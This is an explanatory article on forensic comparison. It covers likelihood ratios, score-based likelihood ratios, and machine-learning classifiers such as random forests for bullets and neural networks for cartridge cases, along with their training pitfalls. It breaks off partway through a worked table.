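# Machine-learning classifiers as score functions in forensic comparison

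## Forensic comparison, likelihood ratios and similarity scores

Forensic comparison is the part of forensic science that deals with whether two items share a source, for example, whether two bullets came from one gun, two letters from one writer, or a mark on a floor from a particular shoe. Trained examiners have mostly judged this by eye. Since about 2000, researchers have also trained computer programs on pairs of items of known origin and used the programs' output to measure how similar a new pair is. Statisticians disagree about the value of this output as evidence.

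Suppose a surgeon removes a bullet from a shooting victim, and the police later find a pistol in a suspect's flat. A laboratory fires the pistol and collects the bullet. The bullet from the victim is the questioned item, because nobody knows which gun fired it, and the test-fired bullet is the known item. The court wants to know whether the suspect's pistol fired the questioned bullet, but the examiner has only the two bullets and the marks on them to work with.

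The marks on a fired bullet come from the barrel. Spiral grooves inside it (the rifling) spin the bullet, and the strips between the grooves press flat bands called lands into its surface. Defects and impurities in the barrel also scratch fine parallel lines, or striae, along each land. In current practice, according to *Automatic Matching of Bullet Land Impressions* (Hare, Hofmann and Carriquiry, 2016), an examiner compares these lines mostly by eye and judges whether they are in "sufficient agreement", a standard that rests on the other comparisons the examiner remembers making. The usual conclusions are identification, exclusion or inconclusive. A working group of firearms experts noted in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, that bullets from crime scenes range from complete to fragments and seldom match the quality of test-fired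 ones.

An examiner who identifies a particular barrel as the source of the marks answers the court's question outright. To do so honestly, the examiner would have to assume that no other barrel could have left such marks, or else judge the other evidence in the case.

### The likelihood ratio

The examiner can instead answer the smaller question of how probable the observed marks would be under each of two hypotheses. The same-source hypothesis is that the suspect's pistol fired both bullets, and the different-source hypothesis is that some other gun fired the questioned one. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the marks under the same-source hypothesis divided by their probability under the different-source hypothesis.

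In *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) explain the likelihood ratio scale to lawyers on behalf of a network of more than 60 European laboratories. A ratio of 10,000 means that the findings are 10,000 times as probable under the first proposition as under the alternative. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and anything below 1 supports the alternative. They also show why the probability of the findings under one proposition is not enough. Gunshot residue on a suspect's hands is consistent with having fired a gun, but it may be just as consistent with having stood near somebody who did.

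Some small numbers, invented for the purpose, show what a court can do with a ratio. Suppose that the other evidence leaves 1,001 pistols that might have fired the bullet, all equally likely, and that one of them is the suspect's. The odds that it was the suspect's pistol, before anyone looks at the marks, are 1 to 1,000. These are the prior odds. Suppose too that marks agreeing this closely turn up in 80% of comparisons where one pistol fired both bullets, and in 0.8% of comparisons where two pistols did. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 0.8, which is 100. Among the thousand other pistols, about eight would leave marks like these by chance. The suspect's pistol would do so with probability 0.8. The odds are now 0.8 to 8, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

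posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives posterior odds of 1 to 10. In another case, a witness and a receipt might already have made the odds even. The same likelihood ratio would then raise them to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

The bullets and the laboratory's work are the same in both cases. Only the prior odds differ, and the examiner has no special knowledge of those. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, set out the usual argument that forensic scientists lack the information needed to assign prior beliefs, so they should report the ratio and let the fact-finder (the judge or jury) finish the inference. Champod and colleagues add the legal reason that only the fact-finder may decide whether the competing claims are true.

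In Champod and colleagues' burglary example, the examiner may say that the DNA profile is more than a billion times more probable if Mr S left the bloodstain than if an unrelated stranger did. Concluding from this that the chance of a stranger having left it is below one in a billion would be wrong. Experts and lawyers easily make this mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, includes wording for experts to put in their reports so that readers do not make it.

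Bayes' theorem governs how one person's beliefs should fit together, so strictly the likelihood ratio and the prior odds should belong to the same person. Statisticians dispute whether a juror can legitimately multiply their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio.

Institutions have largely gone ahead with the likelihood-ratio framework anyway. Morrison's *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (2022) lists the Royal Statistical Society and the American Statistical Association among the bodies that support it. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute had used it in every department since 2010. ISO's international standard on interpretation, *Forensic sciences* (2025), treats likelihood ratios as one type of opinion and keeps categorical opinions as another. Firearms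 examination in the United States has moved more slowly. *Report and Testimony Language of Probabilistic Results for Firearm Forensics* (2025), from OSAC, the body that coordinates American forensic standards, still ranks research into how jurors understand likelihood ratios and algorithm scores as a high priority.

### DNA and pattern evidence

An examiner who uses a likelihood ratio still has to obtain the two probabilities that go into it. Champod and colleagues and the Forensic Science Regulator both allow examiners to assign these from experience, provided the report discloses this. The Regulator prefers a calculated number wherever the data are good enough, and whether they are depends heavily on the kind of evidence.

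Likelihood ratios are relatively easy to calculate for DNA, though mixtures and very small traces are harder. A profile from one person is a short list of categories that is the same every time, so the numerator is close to 1. For the denominator, geneticists know how common each variant is in the population, and the theory of inheritance lets them multiply the frequencies together. If one person in ten shared the suspect's variants at each of ten places in the genome, an unrelated person would match at all ten with a probability of one in ten billion, and the ratio would be ten billion. Morrison thinks that little of what works for DNA will transfer to other fields, because their measurements are continuous, vary within a single source, and have no theory like genetics behind them.

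The settings that Hare and colleagues give for their bullet scans imply that the instrument recorded a height about every 1.6 micrometres. One cross-section of a land 2 millimetres wide is therefore a row of more than a thousand heights, and the next bullet fired through the same barrel gives a somewhat different row. Calculating a likelihood ratio directly from such rows would require a probability model of how they vary between shots from one barrel and between barrels.

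Fingerprints involve far fewer numbers but are still hard to model. Examiners work with minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Neumann and Ausdemore count four variables for each: two coordinates, a type and a direction. A mark with twelve minutiae therefore has 48 variables of three mathematical kinds, and no standard distribution describes them jointly. Neumann and Ausdemore regard the attempts to model handwriting and fingerprints directly as only isolated efforts. Shoe marks pose the same problem, because a sole leaves a slightly different print at every step.

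### One number in place of many

Modelling the resemblance between items, instead of the items themselves, avoids this problem. A score function is any rule or trained model that takes a pair of items and returns one number, the score, summarising how alike they are. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry, 2020) gives a simple example with shoe prints. It treats each image as a list of pixel values and uses the distance between two lists as the score, so a small distance means a close resemblance. An analyst makes many prints with the suspect's shoe and records the distances between them, then records the distances between the suspect's prints and prints from other people's shoes. This produces two sets of single numbers, which statisticians handle well.

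If a distance like the one in the case turned up in 30 of every 100 same-shoe comparisons and in 1 of every 100 others, the ratio would be 30. That is a score-based likelihood ratio, or SLR: a likelihood ratio for the score alone. A feature-based likelihood ratio comes from a probability model of the measurements themselves. Writing x for the known item, y for the questioned item and s(x, y) for their score, the two are:

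feature-based LR = p(x, y | same source) / p(x, y | different sources)

SLR = p(s(x, y) | same source) / p(s(x, y) | different sources)

Here p is a probability or, for continuous measurements, a probability density, which is the height of the distribution's curve at the observed value.

A score that records only similarity leaves out typicality, which is how common the questioned item's characteristics are among the possible sources. Suppose each item has a single measurement and the score is the difference between two items' measurements. A pair measuring 10.0 and 10.1 then gets the same score as a pair measuring 17.0 and 17.1. But if nearly every source in the population measures about 10 and hardly any measures 17, agreement at 17 is much stronger evidence. In Morrison's account, the numerator of the full likelihood ratio measures similarity and the denominator measures typicality, so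 this kind of score loses much of the information that belongs in the denominator. The loss depends on how the score is designed, because a score can also take account of typicality, as *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) points out.

### Common source and specific source

The question of whether two items share a source has two forms. The common-source question is whether the same unknown gun fired the bullets from two shootings, which is all the police can ask if they never find a gun. The specific-source question is whether a particular gun, such as a suspect's pistol, fired the questioned bullet. Firearms examiners face both questions. In the study behind the NIST report, they compared questioned bullets with each other and also compared a questioned bullet with three test shots from one gun.

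The wording changes the calculation. In the common-source version, both items come from sources drawn at random from a population. One hypothesis is that there was a single draw and the other is that there were two. In the specific-source version, the pistol is fixed, nobody disputes that it fired the test bullets, and only the questioned bullet's origin is uncertain. Neumann and Ausdemore say that courts nearly always need the specific-source question answered, but that researchers often build models for the common-source one.

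Neumann and Ausdemore compared the two ratios in a simulation with one measurement per item, where both could be calculated exactly. Across 1,000 simulated pairs in each setting, the common-source ratio was sometimes lower than the specific-source ratio but more often higher. In some pairs the common-source ratio was above 1 while the specific-source ratio was below 1, favouring the suspect. The two agreed only when the known source varied little between samples. DNA profiles vary this little, which Neumann and Ausdemore suggest may be why the field was slow to notice the distinction.

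Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, accept that the ratios differ but think the debate misdescribes them. They argue that both calculations address the same pair of hypotheses, that the items come from one source or from two, but use different amounts of information. They call a source "known" if the laboratory knows its characteristics, whether or not anyone can name it. By this definition, a pistol in the evidence room that an examiner has fired once is only partly known.

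### Classifiers as score functions

Pixel distance is a crude score because it gives a smudge as much weight as a distinctive cut in the sole. Researchers have therefore turned to classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes. Here each example is a pair of items labelled same-source or different-source.

Hare and colleagues' classifier for bullets is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about a pair, such as whether the two surface profiles rise and fall together closely enough, or whether more than a certain number of striae match in a row. Each answer leads to another question or to a final classification of same source or different source. The learning procedure picks the questions and cut-offs that best separate the labelled examples. One tree tends to fit chance patterns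 in its examples too closely, so the procedure grows hundreds, each on a different random sample of the pairs and with a random choice of features available at each question. The score is the fraction of trees that vote for same source, so it is 0.87 if 87 in every 100 do.

*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes the result in terms suited to jurors. Each pair of lands gets a match score from 0 to 1, where 0 indicates different sources and 1 the same source. A score of 0.87 is a share of the random forest's votes and does not necessarily mean an 87% probability that one gun fired both bullets. Garton and colleagues warn that the "probabilities" reported by popular random-forest software often cannot be interpreted that way. The score is also not a likelihood ratio, which requires finding how often such a score occurs among same-source pairs and among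 different-source pairs.

In their introduction, Garton and colleagues noted that researchers had successfully used "black box" classifiers to learn the score by optimising some objective, such as misclassification rates on the training data. They began the next paragraph by regretting "a lack of principled justification for the use of SLRs in court".

Two concerns apply to classifier scores. The first is that training with a misclassification objective counts only right and wrong decisions, so a correct call on 51% of the votes counts as much as a correct call on 99%, although the two pairs may differ greatly as evidence. Hare and colleagues judged their own forest with a 50% cut-off, but thought that such a cut-off would probably be inappropriate in a real case, given the standard of reasonable doubt. The second concern is older and applies to any score-based ratio, even one built on pixel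 distance. Such a ratio is calculated for a summary of the evidence, and a court may mistake it for the ratio for the evidence itself.

Garton and colleagues wrote the sentence about missing justification as part of a defence of score-based likelihood ratios (SLRs). They compared SLRs with the ideal likelihood ratio, which a statistician would obtain from the correct distributions of the original data before reducing them to a score. Nobody can calculate that ratio for real bullets, so they made the comparison in theory and in simulation, and came out in favour of SLRs as decision aids where no full ratio is available. A year earlier, Neumann and Ausdemore had held scores to much the same standard using the Bayes factor, a close relative of the likelihood ratio that also averages over unknown quantities in the model. They concluded that scores might have some merit for making decisions but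 should not be used to update anyone's odds. One of their objections was that some SLRs overstate or understate the evidence unpredictably. Boonstra and colleagues replied that a ratio for a score is a correct update on less information, and that using it leads on average to decisions at least as good as those made without it.

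## Training a classifier to score a pair of items

Hare and colleagues trained their random forest on 35 bullets from ten Ruger pistol barrels. The bullets came from a study led by the firearms examiner James Hamby, in which 507 participants tried to match 15 questioned bullets to 20 known ones, two from each barrel. Ruger had rifled the ten barrels one after another with the same tools, which makes the task harder because the tools may have left similar marks in each barrel.

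A program first reduces each pair of lands to seven numbers, which the forest uses instead of the bullets' surfaces. Most of the method consists of computing those numbers correctly.

### From two lands to seven numbers

From the scan of each land, the program takes one cross-section, a single row of heights running across the striae. The marks are clearest near the base of the bullet, but the base may also be damaged, so Hare and colleagues had the program start low and compare each row with the one 25 micrometres above it. If the two have a correlation of at least 0.95 (1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, 0 that they are unrelated), the surface there is stable and the program uses it. Otherwise it moves up and repeats the comparison. On one land it had to go up to 175 micrometres to get clear of a break. Four of the 210 lands, all with scratches running across the striae,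 failed the check, and Hare and colleagues left them out.

The row still contains the two shoulders, where the land meets the grooves, and the curve of the bullet, both much larger than the scratches. To remove the shoulders, the program smooths the row heavily, finds a peak and then a dip at each end, and discards everything outside the dips. To remove the bullet's curvature, Hare and colleagues fitted a flexible smooth curve, after finding that subtracting an arc of a circle left a pattern behind because a fired bullet is no longer round enough. Subtracting the fitted curve leaves the land's signature, a jagged line whose peaks and valleys are the striae.

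The remaining steps compare two signatures. Two scans never start at exactly the same point, so the program slides one signature along the other to the position where their correlation is highest. It then marks the peaks and valleys on both, and counts a matching stria wherever a peak overlaps a peak or a valley overlaps a valley. It calculates seven features from the aligned pair. The table gives their averages in Hare and colleagues' data, starting with the feature that contributed most to the forest.

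| Feature of a pair of lands | Average for same-source pairs | Average for different-source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the aligned signatures | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Number of matching striae | 15.5 | 4.3 |
| Total height of the matching striae | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Number of non-matching striae | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| Average distance between the signatures (micrometres) | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Longest run of matching striae | 8.5 | 2.3 |
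| Longest run of non-matching striae | 4.8 | 10.2 |

No single feature separates all the matching pairs of lands from the non-matching ones. Firearms examiners have long counted consecutive matching striae, and every pair with thirteen or more in a row was a match. But only 42 of the 172 matching pairs had that many, and one non-matching pair had twelve. A correlation of 0.75 or more identified 97 of the matches, also with no false positives. The remaining matches look like non-matches on one feature or another, which is why a classifier is trained on all seven features.

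### What the bullet forest achieved

When bullets are compared land by land, a pair of lands is same-source only if the same strip of the same barrel marked both. Two bullets from one gun, with six lands each, give 36 pairs, of which six are same-source. Hare and colleagues compared every usable questioned land with every usable known land, which gave 10,384 pairs, 172 of them same-source.

The forest had 300 trees, each grown on a random two thirds of the pairs and tested on the remaining third. The error on these tests, called the out-of-bag error, was 0.39%. This low figure partly reflects how few of the pairs were matches, since answering "different source" every time would have been wrong on only 1.7% of the pairs. The forest missed 39 of the 172 matches (23%) and wrongly declared a match in one of the 10,212 other pairs. With about 60 non-matches for every match, calling a doubtful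 pair different adds little to a tree's overall error.

The paper's abstract reports a perfect result on all 10,384 comparisons, but the finished forest had been trained on those pairs, and any large forest will do nearly as well on its training pairs.

In a better test, reported in their supplement, Hare and colleagues compared the known bullets with each other and the questioned bullets with each other, which gave 10,731 further pairs. The forest missed 18 of the 94 matches (19%) and wrongly matched 9 of the 10,637 non-matches. Hare and colleagues call these rates close to the out-of-bag estimates. That is fair for missed matches, but the false-match rate was almost nine times the estimate. The true ratio is very uncertain, because the two rates rest on nine errors and one error. Every land in the test had already appeared in the training pairs.

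A court needs an answer about whole bullets, and the fixed order of the six lands around each bullet helps provide one. *Hierarchical Decision Ensembles* (2021) explains that each land should match only one land on the other bullet. If land 5 of one bullet corresponds to land 1 of the other, land 6 must correspond to land 2, and so on around the bullet. A true match therefore produces six high scores in a regular pattern among the 36 land-to-land scores. When Hare and colleagues required only two matching lands, even a single decision tree made no errors on whole bullets. They gave this result little weight because there were only 15 questioned bullets.

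### Later tests of the bullet scores

In *Comparison of three similarity scores for bullet LEA matching*, Vanderplas, Nally and colleagues (2020) tested the forest on three sets of Ruger bullets that were not used to train it. LEA stands for land engraved area, called a land here. They compared the forest with two of its input features used alone, the correlation between signatures and the longest run of matching striae. The forest and the correlation both separated same-source from different-source bullets perfectly. For single lands, both had an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-source pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-source pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

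*Comparison of three similarity scores for bullet LEA matching* (2025), a short summary of this study from the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, gives the equal error rates for single lands. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where false matches and missed matches are equally common. It was above 20% for runs of striae and about 5% for both the forest and the correlation, with the forest slightly ahead. On these guns, combining seven features in the forest was therefore barely better than using the correlation alone. The summary also reports that the forest had trouble recognising damage that hid the marks. Ruger barrels mark bullets unusually well, so results may be worse for guns that mark poorly.

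Other hand-made scores have done worse than the forest. In *Adapting the Chumbley Score to Match Striae on Land Engraved Areas*, Krishnan and Hofmann adapted a statistical test for toolmarks and ran it on 85,491 pairs of lands. The test wrongly matched 7.2% of the non-matching pairs and missed 21.4% of the matching pairs.

Scanning seems to add little noise. In a CSAFE experiment, five operators repeatedly scanned nine bullets on two microscopes, and the operator hardly affected the scores. The individual bullets mattered much more.

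Rethwisch and Hofmann (2025), in *Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons*, analysed the largest recent collection, with 40 shots from each of 13 Ruger barrels and 3,120 lands in all. They extracted signatures as Hare and colleagues had, but used the correlation as their score. Six bullets labelled barrel D scored well against each other but badly against the other 34 with that label. The researchers first suspected that someone had scanned the grooves by mistake, but ruled that out. New scans of two of the bullets matched barrel D, while the old scans matched barrel C because someone had mislabelled them.

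In a training set built from the original files, 204 pairs of bullets from different guns (six times 34) would be labelled as coming from the same gun. That is about a quarter of all the pairs labelled as barrel D's. A classifier cannot detect that a label is wrong, so it would be fitted to these labels along with the correct ones.

Rethwisch and Hofmann also checked whether bullets look less alike when the gun has fired more shots between them. As the number of shots between bullets grew, the scores fell in six barrels, hardly changed in four, and showed odd patterns in the other three, one of them probably because of the mislabelling. The researchers drew no general conclusion, but the possible effect is still a reason for care because laboratories tend to collect training bullets in one session, while a crime gun may have fired hundreds of rounds between the shooting and the test.

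### Pairs that share an item

A few items can make many pairs. Comparing all of Hare and colleagues' 206 usable lands with one another produced 21,115 pairs, and each land appeared in 205 of them. A land with faint marks lowers the score of every same-source pair it belongs to, so those pairs are not independent information about how guns behave. The study includes only ten barrels.

Veneri Guarch (2024), in *Resampling methods for score likelihood ratio based inference for source attribution problems*, gives an example in which ten sources with three items each make 435 pairs, of which 30 are same-source and 405 are different-source. Researchers often discard different-source pairs at random until the two groups are equal, because imbalance makes classifiers worse. The remaining pairs are still dependent, since each source supplies three of the 30 same-source pairs and its items also appear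 in different-source pairs. Most standard methods for training classifiers assume independent examples.

Testing can mislead if someone splits the pairs at random into training and test sets, because nearly every item in the test set will also be in the training set. The out-of-bag check has the same weakness. In the bullet study, each questioned land had two partners among the known bullets, so a tree tested on one of those pairs had often trained on the other. The forest's inputs are only seven features and do not include the barrel's identity, which limits the problem. But the test still measures performance on the ten barrels used in training, and a court wants to know how the forest performs on a barrel that was not.

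Statisticians call this leakage, and it is much worse for a model that works on the whole image. *Deep Learning for Forensic Identification of Source* (Patten, Saunders and Puthawala, 2025) describes an earlier neural network that could distinguish cartridge cases from different guns, but only when all the guns were in its training data. Such a network may have learned what cases from those guns look like without learning how to compare two cases from unfamiliar guns.

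The remedy is to split the data by source, so that every bullet from one barrel, or every page by one writer, goes into the same set. In *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to infer what a phone's owner had been doing from the phone's stored movement data, and assigned each volunteer to either training or validation. They then fitted the conversion from score to likelihood ratio on the training volunteers' scores. Models usually separate their training examples more cleanly than new ones, so this could make the ratios too extreme, though testing on the validation volunteers would reveal this.

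Collections from different places can also overlap. One of the bullet sets in CSAFE's summary is labeled Hamby 44. If its bullets came from the ten barrels in Hamby's study, as the label suggests, they were new to the forest, but it had already trained on other bullets from the same barrels.

Even with a clean split, the error rate depends on which different-source pairs are in the test. Pistols of different models often leave visibly different marks, so pairs from them are easy to tell apart. Patten and colleagues tested their own network on 144 cartridge cases from 12 pistols, four each of three models. That makes 9,504 different-source pairs, and 73% of them involve two different models. The scores for different-source pairs formed two humps, one at zero and one slightly higher, and they think the higher one probably comes from different guns of the same model. An error rate for the whole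 set would therefore mostly describe the easier comparisons. If the examiner already knows that the suspect's pistol is the right model, the relevant error rate is the one for the 27% of pairs that come from different pistols of the same model.

### Training on independent pairs

The strictest way to avoid dependence between pairs is to use each source only once. In *Ensemble learning for score likelihood ratios under the common source problem*, Veneri and Ommen (2023) divide the sources into three groups. Each source in the first group supplies one same-source pair, and each source in the second group is paired with one in the third to supply a different-source pair. The pairs are then independent, but there are very few of them. With 150 sources and ten items from each, this procedure keeps only 50 of the 6,750 possible same-source pairs.

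To recover some of the lost information, Veneri and Ommen repeat the draw 50 times, build a complete scoring system from each draw, and combine the 50 results by mean, median or majority vote. They tested this on handwriting. Their software cuts a page into small pen-stroke shapes, roughly one per written character, sorts them into 40 types, and records the share of the page's shapes that falls into each type. For a pair of pages, the features are the 40 differences between these shares, plus the sum of the differences. A random forest turns these 41 numbers into a score. The training pages came from 241 volunteers who had copied out the same letter, and the test pages came from a separate collection by other writers.

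Over 500 repetitions, the conventional system gave misleading ratios for same-writer pairs about two percentage points more often than the combined systems did. The combined systems also varied less when the training sample changed, so a defendant's result would depend less on a random draw. But they gave misleading ratios for different-writer pairs about half a percentage point more often. Those errors can implicate an innocent person, so a court could reasonably prefer the conventional system despite its higher total rate of misleading ratios.

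Using only independent pairs is not always best. In simulations with a simple distance as the score, Veneri Guarch estimated how widely the scores spread, using roughly 500 same-source pairs each time. The estimate for different-source scores was off by 12% on average when the pairs came from 11 sources, and by 2.5% when they came from 1,500. Dependence therefore made the estimates worse when the number of pairs was fixed. But when the number of *sources* was fixed, as it is for a laboratory with a given collection, using all the dependent pairs gave better estimates than keeping only the independent ones. Veneri Guarch adds that the simulations did not cover scores that need training. These results imply that someone planning a collection should add guns or writers before adding more items from each.

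The specific-source question makes the shortage worse, since the same-source pairs must all come from one pistol or one writer. CSAFE's *Handwriting Identification Using Random Forests and Score-Based Likelihood Ratios* (2025) describes a study in which Johnson and Ommen tried a similar random forest on both questions, with samples from 90 writers. In casework, a laboratory may have only a few pages by the suspect. Veneri Guarch proposes creating artificial items that resemble the suspect's and training on those as well.

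### What the training rewards

Suppose two classifiers make the same decision on every pair, but for one group of similar pairs the cautious classifier outputs 0.51 and the confident one 0.99. If 80 in every 100 of these pairs are same-source, both classifiers make 20 mistakes per 100 pairs, and a misclassification objective has the same value for both.

Log-loss does distinguish them. If p is the classifier's output for a pair, the penalty is:

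−ln(p) if the pair is same-source

−ln(1 − p) if the pair is different-source

The confident classifier's penalty is 0.01 for each same-source pair and 4.61 for each different-source pair, which averages 0.93 over the hundred. The cautious classifier's penalty is about 0.7 for either kind of pair and averages 0.68. A classifier that output 0.80, the true share of same-source pairs, would average 0.50, and no other output gives a lower average. If a share q of the pairs are same-source and the classifier outputs p for every pair, the average penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero gives p = q. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

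The complaint about misclassification only loosely fits the bullet forest, however. Random forests normally choose their questions by the Gini index, a measure of how mixed a group is, and Hare and colleagues used the same index to rank their features. For a group with a same-source share of q, the index is 2q(1 − q), which is zero for a pure group. Suppose 100 pairs include 20 same-source pairs, and a question splits them into 50 with no same-source pairs and 50 with 20. The majority answer is "different source" in every group before and after the split, so there are 20 mistakes either way and the question does not reduce misclassification. But it lowers the Gini index from 0.32 to an average of 0.24, so the tree can still use it. Hare and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions afterwards, when they evaluated the forest.

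A random forest's vote share is not a probability because it measures how far the trees agree, which depends on how similar they are. Each tree usually keeps splitting the training data until each final group contains only one class, or nearly so, and then casts one whole vote. Suppose 70% of pairs of a certain kind are same-source. If the forest's 300 trees were all alike and each voted with the majority, the score would be 1.00. If the trees differed a great deal and each followed whichever training example happened to be nearest, the same evidence would score about 0.70.

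The mix of training pairs also affects the score. Hare and colleagues trained their random forest on 60 non-matches per match. If they had thinned the non-matches to equal the number of matches, as Veneri and Ommen's conventional system does, a doubtful pair would have received more votes for same source. Neither mix is related to the prior odds in a case, so converting votes into a likelihood ratio takes a separate step.

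*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) reviews voice-comparison models trained to minimise a smoothed count of wrong decisions, weighted by how serious each error is. This objective measures how well a model separates speakers, but not whether its likelihood ratios have the right size. Vergeer instead trained a model for glass on Cllr, a measure for likelihood ratios that is related to log-loss. The data were the concentrations of 18 elements in 1,053 glass panels, divided by panel into three equal sets. The best version cut Cllr by a factor of 4.5 on average compared with earlier feature-based systems trained on the same type of data. An existing system that corrects its ratios afterwards still outperformed it by a factor of 1.5.

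### Hand-made features or learned ones

A firearms examiner could check all seven of Hare and colleagues' features against the scan. In most current voice and face comparison, a neural network instead turns each recording or image into an embedding, a list of numbers it has learned to produce, and the score is the similarity between two embeddings.

Patten and colleagues applied this to cartridge cases, using the marks that the breech of the gun stamps on the base of the case. They trained on 2,967 cases from 297 guns. The position in which a case lies under the microscope means nothing, so they unrolled each circular image into a rectangle and let the network treat its two ends as joined. The training objective, a contrastive loss, pulls together the embeddings of cases from one gun and pushes apart the rest. For a case a it is:

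log Σ exp(f(a)·f(n)/τ) − average of f(a)·f(p)/τ

Here f is the network, n runs over the cases from other guns, p over the other cases from the same gun, and τ is a fixed setting. The dot product is large when two embeddings point the same way. The most similar cases from other guns dominate the first term, so training focuses on the non-matches that are hardest to tell from matches. Like the vote share, the resulting score cannot be read as a probability.

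On the 12 unfamiliar pistols, the network reached an AUC of 0.892. An established method that needs no training, which divides the image into cells and counts how many agree, reached 0.867. Patten and colleagues checked the network on the test pistols every 20 rounds of training, a thousand times in all, and reported the best figure from each run, which weakens the result. Averaging over neighbouring checks lowered the network's score to 0.885, but they still used the test data to pick the best stretch of each run. They acknowledge that a way to decide when to stop training still needs to be worked out.

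The network produced fewer false matches than the cell-counting method when the cut-off was set to find almost all the true matches, but cell-counting found more true matches when the cut-off was strict enough to make false ones very rare. Patten and colleagues recommend cell-counting where a false match is worse than a missed one. That is the case in most criminal trials, so cell-counting may be the better method there despite its lower AUC.

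Learned features need a lot of suitable data. A first attempt with 120 cases from ten guns was not competitive. Adding 350 images from another 175 guns made the full network worse, and Patten and colleagues suspect the reason is that each of those guns supplied only two cases. Larger networks did not help either. The best network had about 80,000 adjustable parameters, and one with 1.2 million did slightly worse. Hare and colleagues could use only 35 bullets because they had already decided which aspects of a signature to measure.

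A trained classifier's score is also harder to inspect. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, notes that nobody knows whether or how a neural network's score accounts for rarity.

Glass comparison can combine direct modelling with machine learning. The 18 measured concentrations are few enough to model directly. Researchers have also trained random forests on glass, but Vergeer's model models the measurements themselves and uses neural-network training only to set its parameters.

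The glass model is the closest of these systems to casework, because the Netherlands Forensic Institute made the measurements in its own cases between 2020 and 2024, but Vergeer presents it as work in progress. The bullet forest, the cartridge-case network and the handwriting forests are research tools, trained on test shots and on pages that volunteers wrote on request. According to Rethwisch and Hofmann, examiners still compared bullets by eye in 2025.

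## Turning the score into a likelihood ratio

Suppose the bullet forest gives two bullets a score of 0.87. The likelihood ratio for that score depends on which same-source and different-source pairs the laboratory compares it with, and on how it converts the two sets of scores into a ratio. Experts disagree about which pairs to use, and there are several conversion methods.

### Choosing the pairs

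Neumann and Ausdemore sorted the published methods into four constructions. The table shows how each would work for a suspect's pistol and a bullet from a victim.

| Construction | Same-source scores come from | Different-source scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| Common-source | Pairs of bullets from one gun, for many guns | Pairs of bullets from two different guns, for many guns |
| Anchored on the known item | New bullets from the suspect's pistol, compared with its known bullet | Bullets from other guns, compared with the same known bullet |
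| Anchored on the questioned item | The questioned bullet, compared with new test shots from the suspect's pistol | The questioned bullet, again compared with test shots from the suspect's pistol |
| Asymmetric | New bullets from the suspect's pistol, compared with its known bullet | The questioned bullet, compared with test shots from other guns |

The common-source construction takes the least work, because a laboratory can collect both sets of scores once and reuse them. It suits the random forest for bullets, whose training pairs came from ten barrels unconnected with any case. The ratio compares how often two bullets from the same gun, whatever the gun, get a score like the one observed with how often two bullets from different guns do. The suspect's pistol affects the ratio only through the score. Neumann and Ausdemore therefore think that the construction answers the common-source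 question and is irrelevant to most cases.

They tested it in their simulation with one measurement per item, using the squared difference between two items as the score. Like the feature-based common-source ratio, it tended to be higher than the specific-source ratio. If the suspect is guilty, this only exaggerates a correct conclusion, but it can weaken or reverse evidence in favour of an innocent suspect.

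The score-based ratio can also be too low. In one simulated setting, sources in the population average 10 and the suspect's source lies at 0, about three standard deviations away. If the questioned item agrees perfectly with the suspect's source, the specific-source ratio is about 158. The score-based ratio cannot exceed 3.3, because a difference of zero gives the same score at 0 as at 10, where sources are common.

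Anchoring on the known item addresses the specific-source question. The ratio is how often the suspect's pistol would produce a bullet with a similar score against the known one, divided by how often other guns would. Garton and colleagues take this approach in their shoe-print example, using many prints from the suspect's shoe. The method needs repeated samples from the suspect's source, which are easy to get from a pistol in an evidence room but not from the fingers of an uncooperative suspect. Fingerprint researchers have therefore generated artificial marks or assumed a mathematical form for the score distribution. Neumann and Ausdemore found that the anchored ratio mostly approaches the specific-source ratio when known items from the source hardly vary.

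In *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, Geoffrey Morrison objects to this construction. Under the different-source hypothesis, someone other than the suspect left the questioned item, so facts about the suspect give no information about its source. For example, an analyst should not choose a comparison population by the suspect's ethnic origin, though a witness's description of the offender would be a good reason to narrow the population. Measuring how well other sources match the suspect's item similarly makes the denominator depend on the suspect's characteristics.

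### Evidence that supports both sides

Neumann and Ausdemore mainly object that anchoring on the known item is incoherent, because the same questioned item can support either of two rival sources, depending on which one the analyst starts from. Suppose that measurements of items from source A follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 0, those from source B follow one centred on 4, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The questioned item measures −3, and the score is its distance from whichever source the analyst anchors on.

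| Evidence used | Density if A is the source | Density if B is the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement, −3 | 0.0044 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | Favours A, about 490 million to 1 |
| Its distance from A, which is 3 | 0.0089 | 0.24 | Favours B, about 27 to 1 |
| Its distance from B, which is 7 | 0.0044 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | Favours A, about 240 million to 1 |

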